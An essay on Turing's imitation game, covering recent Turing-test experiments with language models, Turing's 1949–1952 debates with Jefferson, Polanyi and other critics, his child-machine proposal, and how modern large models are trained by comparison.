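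Temtsin and her colleagues at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand and Oregon State University came to the opposite conclusion about whether language models can pass. They tried to follow Turing's instructions exactly. They set no time limit, put the interrogator and the contestants in separate rooms, and ran the game between a man and a woman as a baseline. Each person played only once, and the researchers excluded computer scientists and philosophers from the game with the computer because Turing had said in 1952 that the jury should not be expert about machines. The computer failed badly by Turing's own comparison. Interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo correctly in 36 of 37 games, which lasted 14 minutes on average, but were right in only 16 of the 37 baseline games, which lasted 24 minutes on average.

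Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why others found the opposite, and that their result may apply to other language models. Their data give little support for the first idea, since game length had no significant effect on whether the interrogator was right. The choice of model and prompt is a more likely explanation. GPT-4-Turbo was older than the models that passed in San Diego, and the researchers told it to answer formally in no more than two sentences while posing as a student at the university where the interrogators studied or worked. GPT-4o, a closely related model, also did badly in San Diego without a persona. The experiment does not show that GPT-5 would fail.

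Its baseline is more useful, because no other study in this group had measured how often interrogators go wrong when a man imitates a woman. The interrogators' score of 43 per cent did not differ significantly from chance, so the 50 per cent mark that Jones and Bergen used seems a reasonable substitute for Turing's comparison.

A test in Finland removed both the time limit and the persona written by researchers. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because models probably have far less Finnish than English in their training data, and because everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. They gave the model the same description of the experiment that the human players received and let it write its own prompt, adding only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers.

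The 36 games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. A judge typed a question, saw a person's answer next to the model's, chose between them and gave a reason. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict. Seventeen verdicts were right, 16 were wrong, and three judges were too unsure to count either way. Judges who relied on language, most often colloquial wording, were wrong more often than right. Questions about personal experience or the known limits of AI worked somewhat better.

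ChatGPT 5.2 thus worked out for itself how to seem human, which Bergen had doubted the earlier models could do. But with only 36 games and 17 right answers out of 33, the judges' true rate of success could be anywhere from about a third to about two-thirds. They may have had a modest ability to spot the model, which so small an experiment could not detect. Segersven and Henttonen also mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model used the slang correctly but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. A machine's success depends on which people it has to imitate and on what the judges know about them.

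Two other experiments moved further from Turing's rules. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) asked a system to imitate one of the paper's co-authors, using ten years of that person's private messages. The interrogators were the co-author's friends and colleagues. When the system competed with another friend imitating the co-author, the interrogators chose the system as the real one in 7 of 10 rounds. When it competed with the co-author, they chose the co-author in 13 of 20. With such small samples, neither result differs significantly from chance. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), which used spoken dialogues, human judges answered correctly about 73 per cent of the time. Turing had excluded the voice so that it would not affect the result, and that rule evidently still helps machines.

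### What a pass shows

If the game defined thinking, GPT-4.5 would count as thinking when given the persona prompt. With only the basic prompt, the same model would not count as thinking when San Diego students were the interrogators. This absurd consequence is another reason, besides the lookup table, not to treat the game as a definition.

Copeland's reading avoids the problem, because a failure with the basic prompt proves nothing. On that reading, a success would show that the machine thinks, if it played the game well enough. Five minutes of small talk is a weak basis for that judgement. Fifteen minutes with GPT-5 is better, and the untimed Finnish games are closer to what Turing described, though there were too few of them. No study has yet combined a current model, unlimited time, a large sample and, as a baseline, the game between a man and a woman.

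Even after a perfect experiment, sceptics could deny that playing the game well is sufficient for thinking, but they could no longer rely on Shannon and McCarthy's machine, which looks up its replies in a table. The 405 billion adjustable numbers in LLaMa-3.1-405B take up about 6.5 × 10^12 binary digits if each uses 16. That is several thousand times the capacity Turing predicted, but far too little to hold a table with 10^30 entries, so the model must be composing its replies in some other way. Sceptics would have to explain why that method isn't thinking, or argue, as Jones and Bergen's findings suggest, that interrogators reward humanlike manners more than intelligence.

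None of these experiments directly tested the version in which a machine has to pass as a woman, because no machine played it. Jones and Bergen note that the interrogator's task would probably be harder if both contestants pretended to be women, because both would be lying.

For Gonçalves, the game was part of an argument that did not require anyone to play it. But he also quotes Turing's 1948 remark that "the actual production of machines" would probably have some effect on people who rejected the whole idea of machine intelligence. It has had some effect, since people now talk about machines thinking far more readily than they did in 1950, though they may still be contradicted. Temtsin and colleagues put the word "think" in quotation marks when they summarise the claim that language models have passed the test and can therefore think.

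## The dispute with Jefferson and other critics, 1949 to 1952

Turing wrote *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* after months of argument with colleagues who thought he claimed too much for computers. His main opponent was Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, who gave the Lister Oration at the Royal College of Surgeons in London on 9 June 1949. "When we hear it said that wireless valves think," Jefferson told his audience, "we may despair of language." (Valves were the vacuum tubes that did the switching in early computers.)

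The *British Medical Journal* printed the lecture two weeks later as *The mind of mechanical man* (Jefferson, 1949). Jefferson said he would agree that "machine equals brain" only if a machine could write a sonnet or compose a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had done so. He said no mechanism could feel grief when its valves fused, be warmed by flattery or be "charmed by sex". Gonçalves, in *Can machines think?*, adds that Jefferson had political and religious worries, fearing that the idea of people thinking like machines suited certain political dogmas and weakened beliefs that kept people behaving well.

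*The Times* reported the lecture the next day and asked the Manchester computing laboratory for a reply. Turing told the newspaper he saw no reason why the machine should not enter any field of the human intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms". He included even sonnets, though he thought the comparison a little unfair because another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine. He also said that the university wanted to find out how far the machine could think for itself. Hodges points out in *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* that this was in no way the laboratory's official purpose, and that neither Max Newman nor the engineer F. C. Williams would have said it.

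The *British Medical Journal* supposed in an editorial that Turing did not mean his remark about sonnets very seriously. Whether or not he did, the remark missed Jefferson's point. Jefferson cared about whether the poem came from thoughts and emotions, not about who would enjoy it.

### The discussion in the philosophy department

On 27 October 1949 Dorothy Emmet, a philosopher at Manchester, brought Turing, Newman, Jefferson and others together to discuss the mind and the computing machine. Some weeks earlier, Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who had moved to a chair in social studies in 1948, had sent Newman and Turing a statement. *Michael Polanyi* (Blum, 2010) includes the statement and the minutes of the discussion.

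Polanyi began with Gödel's theorem and a version of the mathematical objection, then turned to the law. Reformers in France and Switzerland had tried to make judges apply the written code strictly, but had failed because no rule can specify how to apply itself to every case. Applying a rule takes judgement, which the philosopher Immanuel Kant had described as a talent that people can practise but cannot be taught. Polanyi concluded that nobody could build this judgement into a machine. He thought that scientists also used it whenever they decided which conclusions to accept from their evidence.

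Someone wrote objections on a copy of the statement. Polanyi had claimed that our minds do not share the limits of formal languages, and the reader wrote above this, "But they are. Otherwise we get into the paradoxes." Blum thinks the handwriting could be Turing's.

The rough minutes, which Copeland published as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, show a wandering conversation. Newman answered Polanyi that a machine could generate Gödel's new statements, since a definite rule produces them. He thought it more interesting to ask whether a machine could have written Gödel's original paper, and he expected experiment rather than logic to settle the matter. The physiologists talked at length about brain waves and the memory of the octopus. When Emmet asked whether anyone could put a purpose into a machine, Turing said that trial and error and the use of earlier combinations would do it. He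 also said that a machine that reached a contradiction could go back over the steps that led to it. Jefferson asked whether human beings did that. Turing replied that mathematicians did, and someone murmured, "are mathematicians human beings?"

There seems to have been a second meeting. In *Manchester minds and MIT ones*, Jonathan Swinton reproduces a note to Warren McCulloch from Yule Bogue, a neighbour of Newman's who worked in the chemical industry. Bogue described "an amusing evening discussion" a few days earlier with Turing, Jefferson, Polanyi and others. Gonçalves dates the discussion to December because the note was a Christmas greeting and Jefferson remembered Turing cycling home from his house after midnight in winter rain. Gonçalves believes that Turing and Jefferson had their liveliest argument that night, since he finds no exchange between them in the October minutes. The minutes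 do contain one, about contradictions, but it is so short that a longer argument in December is still plausible.

### Feeling and thinking

In October Emmet had suggested that the vital difference was that a machine is not conscious. Turing answered with the example of someone adding figures on a blackboard. The person may follow the method consciously but is not conscious of the nerve cells that are also at work. Turing wanted to distinguish following the method from the activity of the nerve cells.

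Turing took the objection from Jefferson's lecture when he answered it in print. In its most extreme form, he wrote, it implies that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking. By the same reasoning, the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man, which is solipsism, the view that one can be certain only of one's own mind. To avoid arguing about this for ever, Turing wrote, people normally adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He was sure that Jefferson did not want to be a solipsist, and thought he would probably accept the imitation game instead.

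Turing compared the game to a *viva voce*, an oral examination that shows whether a student has understood something or merely learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, a machine has written a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether a spring day would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests a winter's day, which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then argues that Mr Pickwick, the genial hero of Dickens's first novel, calls Christmas to mind, that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick would surely not object to the comparison. The machine doubts that the examiner is serious, because "a winter's day" means a typical one.

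The philosopher Wolfe Mays, who had been at the October discussion, replied with *Can Machines Think?* in the journal *Philosophy*. He denied that Jefferson's argument had anything to do with solipsism, arguing that people can be directly aware of their own feelings and still know indirectly about other people's. He also considered the examination irrelevant because Jefferson had made a claim about causes. A machine's ability to write and discuss sonnets would not prove that feelings had produced them, rather than a bank of relays or a regiment of monkeys at typewriters.

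Mays was right about solipsism. Turing offered Jefferson a choice between two positions when there was at least one more. I can infer that you have feelings from your behaviour and from the likeness of your body and brain to mine, whereas with a machine I have only the behaviour. But the monkeys are a poor example. They might type a sonnet by luck, but they could not then defend its wording against questions that nobody had prepared them for. The examination therefore rules out what Jefferson called "the chance fall of symbols", but it cannot show that the machine felt anything.

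Turing did not say that a machine could feel. He accepted that consciousness was mysterious, but doubted that anyone had to solve the mystery before deciding whether machines think. For Jefferson and Mays, feeling was part of what "thinking" meant. Mays said that Turing and Jefferson were speaking two languages, one physical and one psychological, and that Turing kept borrowing from the second. He wondered whether "punishing" a machine amounted to more than switching off its power. This was a little unfair, because Turing had defined rewards and punishments by their effect on later behaviour and stated that the definitions did not presuppose any feelings.

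### Giving an order and foreseeing its result

Another objection dated from the 1840s, when the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

Douglas Hartree, who had supported the ACE, had been protesting against the phrase "electronic brain" since November 1946. That month *The Daily Telegraph* interviewed him and Turing about the ACE. Turing foresaw a time, possibly in thirty years, when asking the machine a question would be as easy as asking a man. Hartree said that the recent fashion for decrying human reason led "straight to Nazism". Yet in his 1949 book *Calculating Instruments and Machines*, where he quoted Ada Lovelace, he left open whether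 engineers could build a machine that learned. Turing said he was in "thorough agreement" with that. He argued that Lovelace had no evidence that the machines of her day could be original, but that this did not prove they couldn't be. If any discrete-state machine could be original, the Analytical Engine could have mimicked it, given enough storage and speed.

Some people rephrased the objection as the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise. Turing replied that machines surprised him very often. He would hastily assume that the voltage in one place was the same as in another, forget the assumption, and then be astonished by the result. The answer is amusing but weak, since it shows only that he was careless. He expected his critic to say that the creative act was Turing's own, and thought that this led back to the argument from consciousness.

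Turing's better answer to Lovelace's objection was that people wrongly assume a mind that knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. Someone can give an order without knowing what will result, so a machine that works out the consequences may produce results that are new to its programmer. A machine that learns is even harder to predict, because its teacher will often be largely ignorant of what is going on inside it. Turing also noticed that Lovelace wrote that the engine can do what we know how to order, without the word "only", so her statement allows that it might do other things as well. He also asked who could be certain that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by teaching.

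This removes the usual reason for thinking a machine can't have a valuable new idea, which is that a programmer must already have had every idea the program produces, but it doesn't prove that a machine can have one.

Gonçalves thinks Hartree's opposition helped lead Turing to learning machines, because he finds no mention of learning in Turing's writings before the *Telegraph* interview. The timing is suggestive, but very little that Turing wrote about machine intelligence before then survives, and Copeland thinks the lost Bletchley Park paper probably dealt with learning.

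### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

In his 1950 paper, Turing discussed a point similar to Polanyi's about judges, using traffic lights as the example. A driver's rule may be to stop at red and go at green, but a fault could make both lights appear together. Stopping is perhaps safest, but it may cause difficulty later. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules for every eventuality.

Turing rejected the argument that people cannot be machines. As he reconstructed it, anyone who lived entirely by fixed rules would be no better than a machine, but nobody has a complete set of such rules, so people are not machines. The same faulty reasoning would show that anything that is not a dog is not an animal. Turing suspected that the argument seemed convincing because people confused rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are precepts that someone can know and act on,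 such as stopping at a red light. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, such as Turing's example, "if you pinch him he will squeak".

Replacing the rules with laws improves the logic, because Turing accepted that being governed by such laws is the same as being some sort of machine. But it makes the other premise, that there are no such laws, hard to defend. We can discover laws of behaviour only through scientific observation, and we can never say we have searched enough to rule them out.

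In October 1949, Polanyi said that one can fully specify a machine but not a mind. Turing answered that people called the mind unspecifiable only because nobody had specified it yet, and that it would be impossible to find out the program of even quite a simple machine. In 1950 he gave an example, a small program he had put on the Manchester computer. It used 1,000 units of storage, took a sixteen-figure number and replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough about the program from its replies to predict its reply to an untried number. Asking a question every two seconds for a thousand years would cover about one in 600,000 of the possible numbers.

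The program shows that failing to find the rules behind some behaviour is no evidence that there are none, but it does not show that a brain follows any. Polanyi also had a different answer, since he was talking about the mind. In a later account of the meeting, quoted by Blum, Mays remarked that Turing was identifying the mind with the brain, which Polanyi would not do. Polanyi's position committed him to one of two claims, and he had no physiological evidence for either. He wrote that if the brain works as a machine, it cannot determine the mind, and if it does determine the mind, it must obey "hitherto inconceivable laws".

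### Souls, strawberries and telepathy

Turing dealt with the remaining objections more quickly. One was that God gives immortal souls only to human beings. Turing replied that this claim limited God's power, since God could surely give a soul to an elephant if He saw fit. People who built thinking machines would be doing no more than parents do, "providing mansions for the souls that He creates". He admitted theological arguments did not impress him much, and recalled that people had once used the Bible to argue against Copernicus. The "heads in the sand" objection was that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope they are impossible. Turing thought this called for consolation more than refutation.

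Other critics granted that machines might do a good deal, but insisted that some things would always be beyond them. Turing's examples of such things include being kind, having a sense of humour, falling in love and enjoying strawberries and cream. He believed that people were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly and made for one narrow purpose, and that many of the limits came from small storage. He thought that making a machine enjoy strawberries and cream might be possible but would be "idiotic". Mays complained that Turing gave no reason for this. Mays also doubted that storage could grow as much as Turing needed. He thought that a machine able to imitate the brain, as large as the Empire State Building and powered by Niagara Falls, would remain science fiction. He conceded that he might be wrong about the limits on size, and engineers later proved him wrong by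 making the parts smaller.

One physiological objection was that the nervous system is continuous, so a small error in the size of one impulse may make a large difference to the next. Turing compared the nervous system to a differential analyser, a calculating machine with smoothly varying parts. He argued that a digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact answers but could give answers of the right sort. Asked for the value of π, the computer might choose at random among numbers from 3.12 to 3.16, most often 3.14, and an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. This is enough for the imitation game, in which a machine must be convincing but need not copy any particular brain.

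Turing called the objection from extra-sensory perception "quite a strong one". He considered the statistical evidence for telepathy overwhelming, which few scientists would say now. A telepathic man might correctly guess the suit of a hidden card 130 times out of 400, while a computer managed only 104, so the interrogator could tell which was the machine. Turing proposed a "telepathy-proof room" to prevent this.

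### How far the critics shaped the paper

Turing named Jefferson and Hartree and quoted them both, so nobody doubts that he was answering them. Gonçalves goes further and argues that the dispute shaped the imitation game itself. He thinks Turing gave up chess as his main test because Polanyi dismissed it as an art that a machine could perform by rule. The evidence is weak. The October minutes do not mention chess, and Gonçalves relies on a passage Polanyi published nine years later, which contains Polanyi's own remark about chess but no account of what Turing had argued. In any case, Turing had already written in 1948 that learning languages would be the most impressive test, and had passed it over as impractical.

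There is much better evidence that Jefferson influenced the conversation. Turing's offprint of the lecture, now at King's College, has heavy pencil marks beside two passages. One is the demand for a sonnet, and the other describes how René Descartes proposed in 1637 to tell people from machines by talking to them. The conversation combines the two by having a machine answer questions about its own sonnet.

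Gonçalves also explains why Turing's game includes a man who pretends to be a woman. Jefferson had discussed the physiologist Grey Walter's mechanical tortoises, which moved towards or away from light. He said a real tortoise would find one "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate", and attributed peculiarities of behaviour to sex hormones. Gonçalves argues that Turing replied by designing a game in which a player without the relevant hormones imitates the other sex, to show that such behaviour can be learned. He concedes that Turing never addressed the tortoise directly. By Gonçalves's own description, Turing did not mark that passage either, although the passage about the sonnet does include the phrase "charmed by sex". Copeland offers a simpler explanation, supported by Turing's wording, that the man and the woman provide a standard for scoring the machine. Jefferson's remarks about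 hormones may have given Turing the idea, but nobody has shown that they did.

According to Gonçalves, the quarrel also explains why Robin Gandy, Turing's friend and doctoral student, remembered the 1950 paper as propaganda. Gandy published that recollection only in 1996, but the paper supports it. Turing admitted that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature", and said that if he had, he would not have taken such pains over his opponents' fallacies. He described two of his own analogies as "recitations tending to produce belief". Yet he also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment, which could also show that he was wrong.

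### The BBC discussion

On 10 January 1952, Turing, Newman and Jefferson recorded a discussion for BBC radio in London, chaired by the Cambridge philosopher Richard Braithwaite. According to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, the BBC paid Turing a fee of 20 guineas plus his train fare and hotel. The BBC broadcast *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952) on 14 January and again on 23 January. It is the earliest known recorded discussion of artificial intelligence.

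Mays had consulted the *Oxford English Dictionary*, which contrasted a machine with a being that has "life, consciousness and will", so that "thinking machine" came close to a contradiction. On the radio Turing said that if he had to define thinking, he could probably say only that it was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head", but he saw no need to agree on a definition. He wanted instead to separate the properties of a brain that the speakers wished to discuss from those they did not. Nobody cares, for instance, that a brain has the consistency of cold porridge, or would say that a machine cannot think because it is hard. He then proposed his test with a jury, without claiming that any machine could pass it, and suggested calling the machines that passed "Grade A" so as not to beg the question.

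This was more careful than anything in the 1950 paper, and it left little room for objections about definitions. But Jefferson could accept all of it and still ask whether emotion mattered or was as irrelevant as the brain's porridge-like consistency. He objected repeatedly during the broadcast, though he thought highly of Turing, and said after Turing's death that he "had real genius, it shone from him".

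A month later Jefferson lectured in Manchester on the workings of the human mind. Blum prints notes on the lecture that Polanyi probably typed. Jefferson had heard of a machine that took 15 minutes over a chess problem that a man could solve in seconds, presumably Prinz's program. He was now willing to call this thinking "of a sort", and explained that people added the reservation for fear that humans might be considered mere machines. His view on originality had not changed. A machine's results might be surprising, he held, but one could always have thought of them in advance. He also suggested that art and literature had developed as people put words to the impressions of their senses. Someone asked whether music had developed in the same way, and Jefferson replied that this left out emotion.

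## The child machine: Turing's plan for reaching adult intelligence

After answering his critics, Turing used the last pages of his 1950 paper to consider how to produce a machine that could play the imitation game. He expected the obstacle to be writing the program, not building the hardware. His forecast called for 10^9 binary digits of storage, which he estimated was half the capacity of the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and the parts of existing machines that corresponded to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than the cells themselves.

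Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day. Sixty people working at his pace for fifty years, without a day off, would write about 1.1 × 10^9 digits. That would be just about enough to finish the program by the end of the century, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". Turing thought "some more expeditious method" was desirable.

This estimate is rough. It assumes that people would have to write everything in the store by hand, although much of it might be facts or working notes, and that programmers never make mistakes. But even if it is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, writing an adult mind line by line would be a very large job.

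### A notebook with blank pages

Turing attributed an adult mind to its initial state at birth, its education, and its other experience. A programmer who imitates an adult mind has to reproduce the results of all three at once. Turing proposed to program only the initial state and let the machine acquire the rest. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that something like it would be easy to program. As a first approximation, he assumed that educating this child machine would take about as much work as educating a human child.

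Turing did not expect anyone to find a good child machine on the first attempt. An experimenter would teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. He compared this process with evolution.

| In evolution | In the experiment |
|---|---|
| Hereditary material | Structure of the child machine |
| Mutations | Changes to the child machine |
| Natural selection | The experimenter's judgement |

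Turing hoped the experiment would go faster than evolution, because survival is a slow way of measuring an advantage. An experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can think of a change that might fix it, instead of waiting for a lucky mutation. He did not discuss how much time and effort the trials would take. If each machine needs as much teaching as a child, comparing ten designs takes as much teaching as raising ten children, unless the better designs can be identified early.

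Turing thought the child machine could be educated without a complete body. His 1948 report considered replacing every part of a man with machinery, including television cameras, microphones and wheels, and letting the result "roam the countryside" to find things out for itself, as *Child machines* (Proudfoot, 2017) describes. Turing called this probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but too slow and impracticable. Some colleagues joked about a robot that would live "on twigs and scrap iron". In 1950 he cited Helen Keller, the American writer who had been deaf and blind from infancy, to show that education is possible whenever teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. But he ruled out sending the machine to school, because the other children would make "excessive fun of it".

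### Why rewards are not enough

Turing trained his P-type machine with rewards and punishments in 1948. In 1950 he argued that they could be only part of teaching, because if a teacher communicates in no other way, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the total number of rewards and punishments.

His example was *Casabianca*, a poem that generations of British schoolchildren learned by heart. The child has to discover the text by asking yes-or-no questions, and every "no" is a blow. Identifying one letter takes up to five questions, because five answers can distinguish 32 possibilities. The first line, "The boy stood on the burning deck", has 27 letters and so takes up to 135 questions. If about half the answers are "no", the child receives more than sixty blows for the first of the poem's forty lines. A child who knows English could guess whole words and receive fewer blows,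 but would still, as Turing put it, "feel very sore indeed".

The machine therefore needed other, "unemotional" channels of communication. The teacher would use rewards and punishments to train it to obey orders in some language, such as a symbolic one, and would then send the orders through these channels. A single typed message could then convey the whole line of verse. But Turing's limit still applies while the machine is learning the language from rewards and punishments. That might be practical for a small code of commands, but it would be very slow for English.

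### Built-in logic and the use of chance

Turing left open how much the child machine should contain at the start. It could be as simple as possible, or it could have a complete system of logical inference built in. In the second case, most of the store would hold definitions and propositions, each with a label such as established fact, conjecture, proved theorem or statement by an authority. Some propositions would be "imperatives", which the machine would act on as soon as it classed them as well established.

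If the teacher says, "Do your homework now," the machine records as a fact that the teacher said this. It already holds as a fact that everything the teacher says is true. It infers the imperative "Do your homework now" from these two facts and starts the homework.

Logic permits many steps at any point in an argument, and most of them are no use. Turing wanted other imperatives to govern the choice, such as a rule never to use a method when another has proved quicker. He wrote that these choices make the difference between "a brilliant and a footling reasoner", though both may reason soundly. The teacher could supply some of these rules, and the machine could work out others from experience. The logic itself did not have to rule out every contradiction, because a warning against certain risky steps could keep the machine from reaching one, much as people avoid falling over an unfenced cliff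 by not going too near the edge.

He also thought it wise to include a random element. He saw learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and he illustrated searching with the puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can try 51, 52 and so on, or pick numbers at random. Random picking requires no record of what one has tried, and it cannot get stuck in a long stretch without solutions.

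The example is odd because the puzzle has only one answer, 81. Counting up from 51 finds it on the 31st attempt, while random picking with repeats would take 149 attempts on average. Turing said himself that his argument for random search needs many solutions, and he thought many forms of behaviour would probably satisfy a teacher.

Turing argued that what a machine learned in this way would never be completely certain, because if it were, it could not be unlearnt. He expected human fallibility to appear in the machine naturally, without special coaching.

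### The schoolmaster's two keys

The 1950 paper does not describe how a child machine would store its experience or use it. *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), a talk to the '51 Society in Manchester, sketches how it could do both.

Turing's machine would communicate by typewriter and spend most of its time on games such as chess, Go and possibly bridge. He was anxious to prevent a kind of cheating in which someone plans a design in advance and arranges the lessons to produce it. He had done much the same in 1948, when he trained the P-type to match a table he had already written. He therefore proposed to entrust the machine's education to a "highly competent schoolmaster" who was interested in the project but had no detailed knowledge of the machine's inner workings. The mechanic who built it could repair it, or return it to an earlier state and ask for the lessons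 again, but could not teach. Turing did not intend these rules for the experimental stage, because their only purpose was to prove the mechanic's honesty.

The machine's memory would be a chronological list of everything said to it, everything it had said, and every move it had made. It would also keep "indexes of experiences". One might list words alphabetically with the times they had occurred, and another might list patterns of pieces on a Go board. Later the memory could include parts of the machine's own internal state, so that it would begin to remember what its thoughts had been.

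The machine needed some idea of a favourable outcome to judge whether an earlier choice had turned out well. The schoolmaster would have two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. The machine would also come to treat things that had regularly accompanied pleasure as desirable, and things that had accompanied pain as undesirable. It might learn to recognise the schoolmaster's expressions of anger so well that he no longer had to "apply the cane".

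When the machine had to choose, it would look up features of the present situation in its indexes and find what it had done in similar situations and how those choices turned out. If the past cases disagreed, a crude rule would do at first, such as taking the choice with the most votes in its favour. Turing did not work through an example, but suppose the machine is playing chess and can either castle, which moves its king to safety, or take a pawn.

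| Feature found in an index | What it did then | Key pressed | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its king is in the centre | castled | pleasure | castle |
| The opponent's queen is out early | castled | pleasure | castle |
| A pawn is undefended | took the pawn | pleasure | take the pawn |
| An enemy rook faces its king | took a pawn | pain | none |

Castling wins by two votes to one. The rule is crude because it counts only votes in favour, so the painful memory in the last row has no effect, and because it gives a trivial resemblance as much weight as an important one. Turing expected an educated machine to investigate such rules and find better ones itself, using a further index. He thought the crude rules might do well enough until then, since engineers often solve problems by rules of thumb.

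Each machine would also have a tape of random 0s and 1s to use in making choices, and the experimenter could interfere by dictating some of those choices. If he dictated ten and the machine developed well, about one in 1,024 machines left to choose at random could be expected to develop equally well, because it would make the same ten choices by chance.

Turing never built this machine. Anthony Oettinger wrote a much simpler program with a similar use of memory, which ran in 1951 on EDSAC, the computer at Cambridge. He had taken up Turing's views on learning and, according to Proudfoot, described the program as a child machine. It simulated a small child on a shopping trip, stored which shops stocked which goods, and went straight to the right shop the next time.

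### Muggleton's reading

In *Alan Turing and the development of Artificial Intelligence*, Stephen Muggleton, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, finds a more definite recommendation in Turing's 1950 paper. He reads its last section as a comparison of three strategies. He argues that Turing rejected programming by hand because it would take about sixty workers fifty years, and learning from a blank start because rewards carry too little information. On this reading, Turing recommended the third strategy, a combination of logic, probability, learning and background knowledge, as the most promising. In lecture slides of the same title, Muggleton (2012) called the 1950 paper a fifty-year research programme for "Logic-based Machine Learning".

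That describes Muggleton's own field, inductive logic programming, in which a program receives background facts and examples as logical statements and searches for rules that connect them. Given a list of parents and their children and a few examples of grandparents, such a program can find the rule that a grandparent is a parent of a parent.

The paper partly supports Muggleton. Turing wrote more about the logical version of the child machine than about the simple one, and he wanted it to form new rules by "scientific induction". But he said that "opinions may vary" about how complex the child machine should be, and offered built-in logic as an alternative to making it as simple as possible. Because rewards convey little information, he proposed a second channel of communication, which either kind of machine could use. Muggleton treats this channel and the built-in logic as a single proposal.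 Turing rejected learning from rewards alone, but he did not choose between a simple child machine and a logical one.

Muggleton also picks out a question from Turing's paper that was, in his view, still entirely open. Turing compared most minds to an atomic pile below critical size, in which the disturbance caused by each neutron from outside dies away. An idea presented to such a mind produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. In a few minds, one idea sets off a whole theory, and Turing asked whether a machine could be made "super-critical" in this sense. Muggleton thought this would require a great deal of background knowledge, and that the World Wide Web was an obvious source. Developers have since trained machines to predict text from the web, rather than giving them its contents as statements in logic.

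### How developers train large models now

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the whole process for a family of six language models. The largest has about 375 billion adjustable numbers, which contain no knowledge of any language before training, so the model begins much like Turing's notebook. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicted the next token (a word or part of a word) in web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. It processed 15.1 trillion tokens, then another 1.9 trillion of more carefully chosen material, including examples of following instructions.

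Reinforcement learning comes next. In training for web search, for example, the model tries each of 64 tasks 32 times, and another language model checks each final answer. Training then makes the choices in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in worse ones less likely. Finally, the developers train the model on worked demonstrations to fix remaining weaknesses.

Rewards and punishments are thus still one part of the teaching, as Turing said they should be. His argument about information has also survived. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* points out that reinforcement learning provides only about one binary digit of information per attempt, however long the attempt is, while training on text provides information with every token. The company trained a model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which at that rate provides at most about 320,000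 digits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-known reasoning model, made 5.3 million attempts. At the same rate, its rewards supplied about half of one per cent of the 10^9 digits that Turing thought the imitation game needed. K2-Horizon's graders sometimes give partial marks, which can provide slightly more information per attempt.

The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers a speculative explanation of why the small amount of information in rewards can have such large effects. Every reward concerns success at the task, while most of what a model learns by predicting text is unrelated to it. That information can therefore improve a model that is already close to succeeding, but it could not teach a model language from nothing. Turing wanted to teach the machine a language through rewards and then give it lessons in that language. If this explanation is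 right, developers were wise to reverse his order, letting the model learn language from text before using rewards.

Chance also has the role Turing gave it. The 32 attempts at a task differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. If all of them receive the same score, the K2-Horizon developers discard the group, because identical scores don't distinguish good choices from bad ones. Developers also compare designs, as Turing suggested, but without fully training each one. The K2-Horizon team first used small-scale experiments to settle its main pretraining decisions.

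### A child's words and a model's

Pretraining differs most plainly from a child's education in the amount of material. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) estimates that a child has met between 100 million and 1 billion words by the age of 13. The largest K2-Horizon model was pretrained on roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand times as many, after allowing for tokens that are shorter than words. Amounts this large are not unusual, since three much smaller open models listed in *Structure Over Scale* (2026) were trained on about 15 to 36 trillion tokens. Turing assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child, which was wrong for machines of this kind.

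Grammar accounts for little of the difference. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026) compares small models trained on amounts of text closer to a child's, and finds that much of what they learn about syntax comes from the first 10 million words. A child encounters that many in a little over a year, by the lower estimate above. There were exceptions, such as forming questions, which the models did about as badly after 50 million words as after 10 million. Most of the trillions of tokens go towards a breadth of knowledge and skills that no 13-year-old has. A child also learns from seeing, touching and being answered, which a word count leaves out. Researchers still do not know what makes children such efficient learners, and *Baby Scale* (2026) investigates this by training models on the language that individual children heard.

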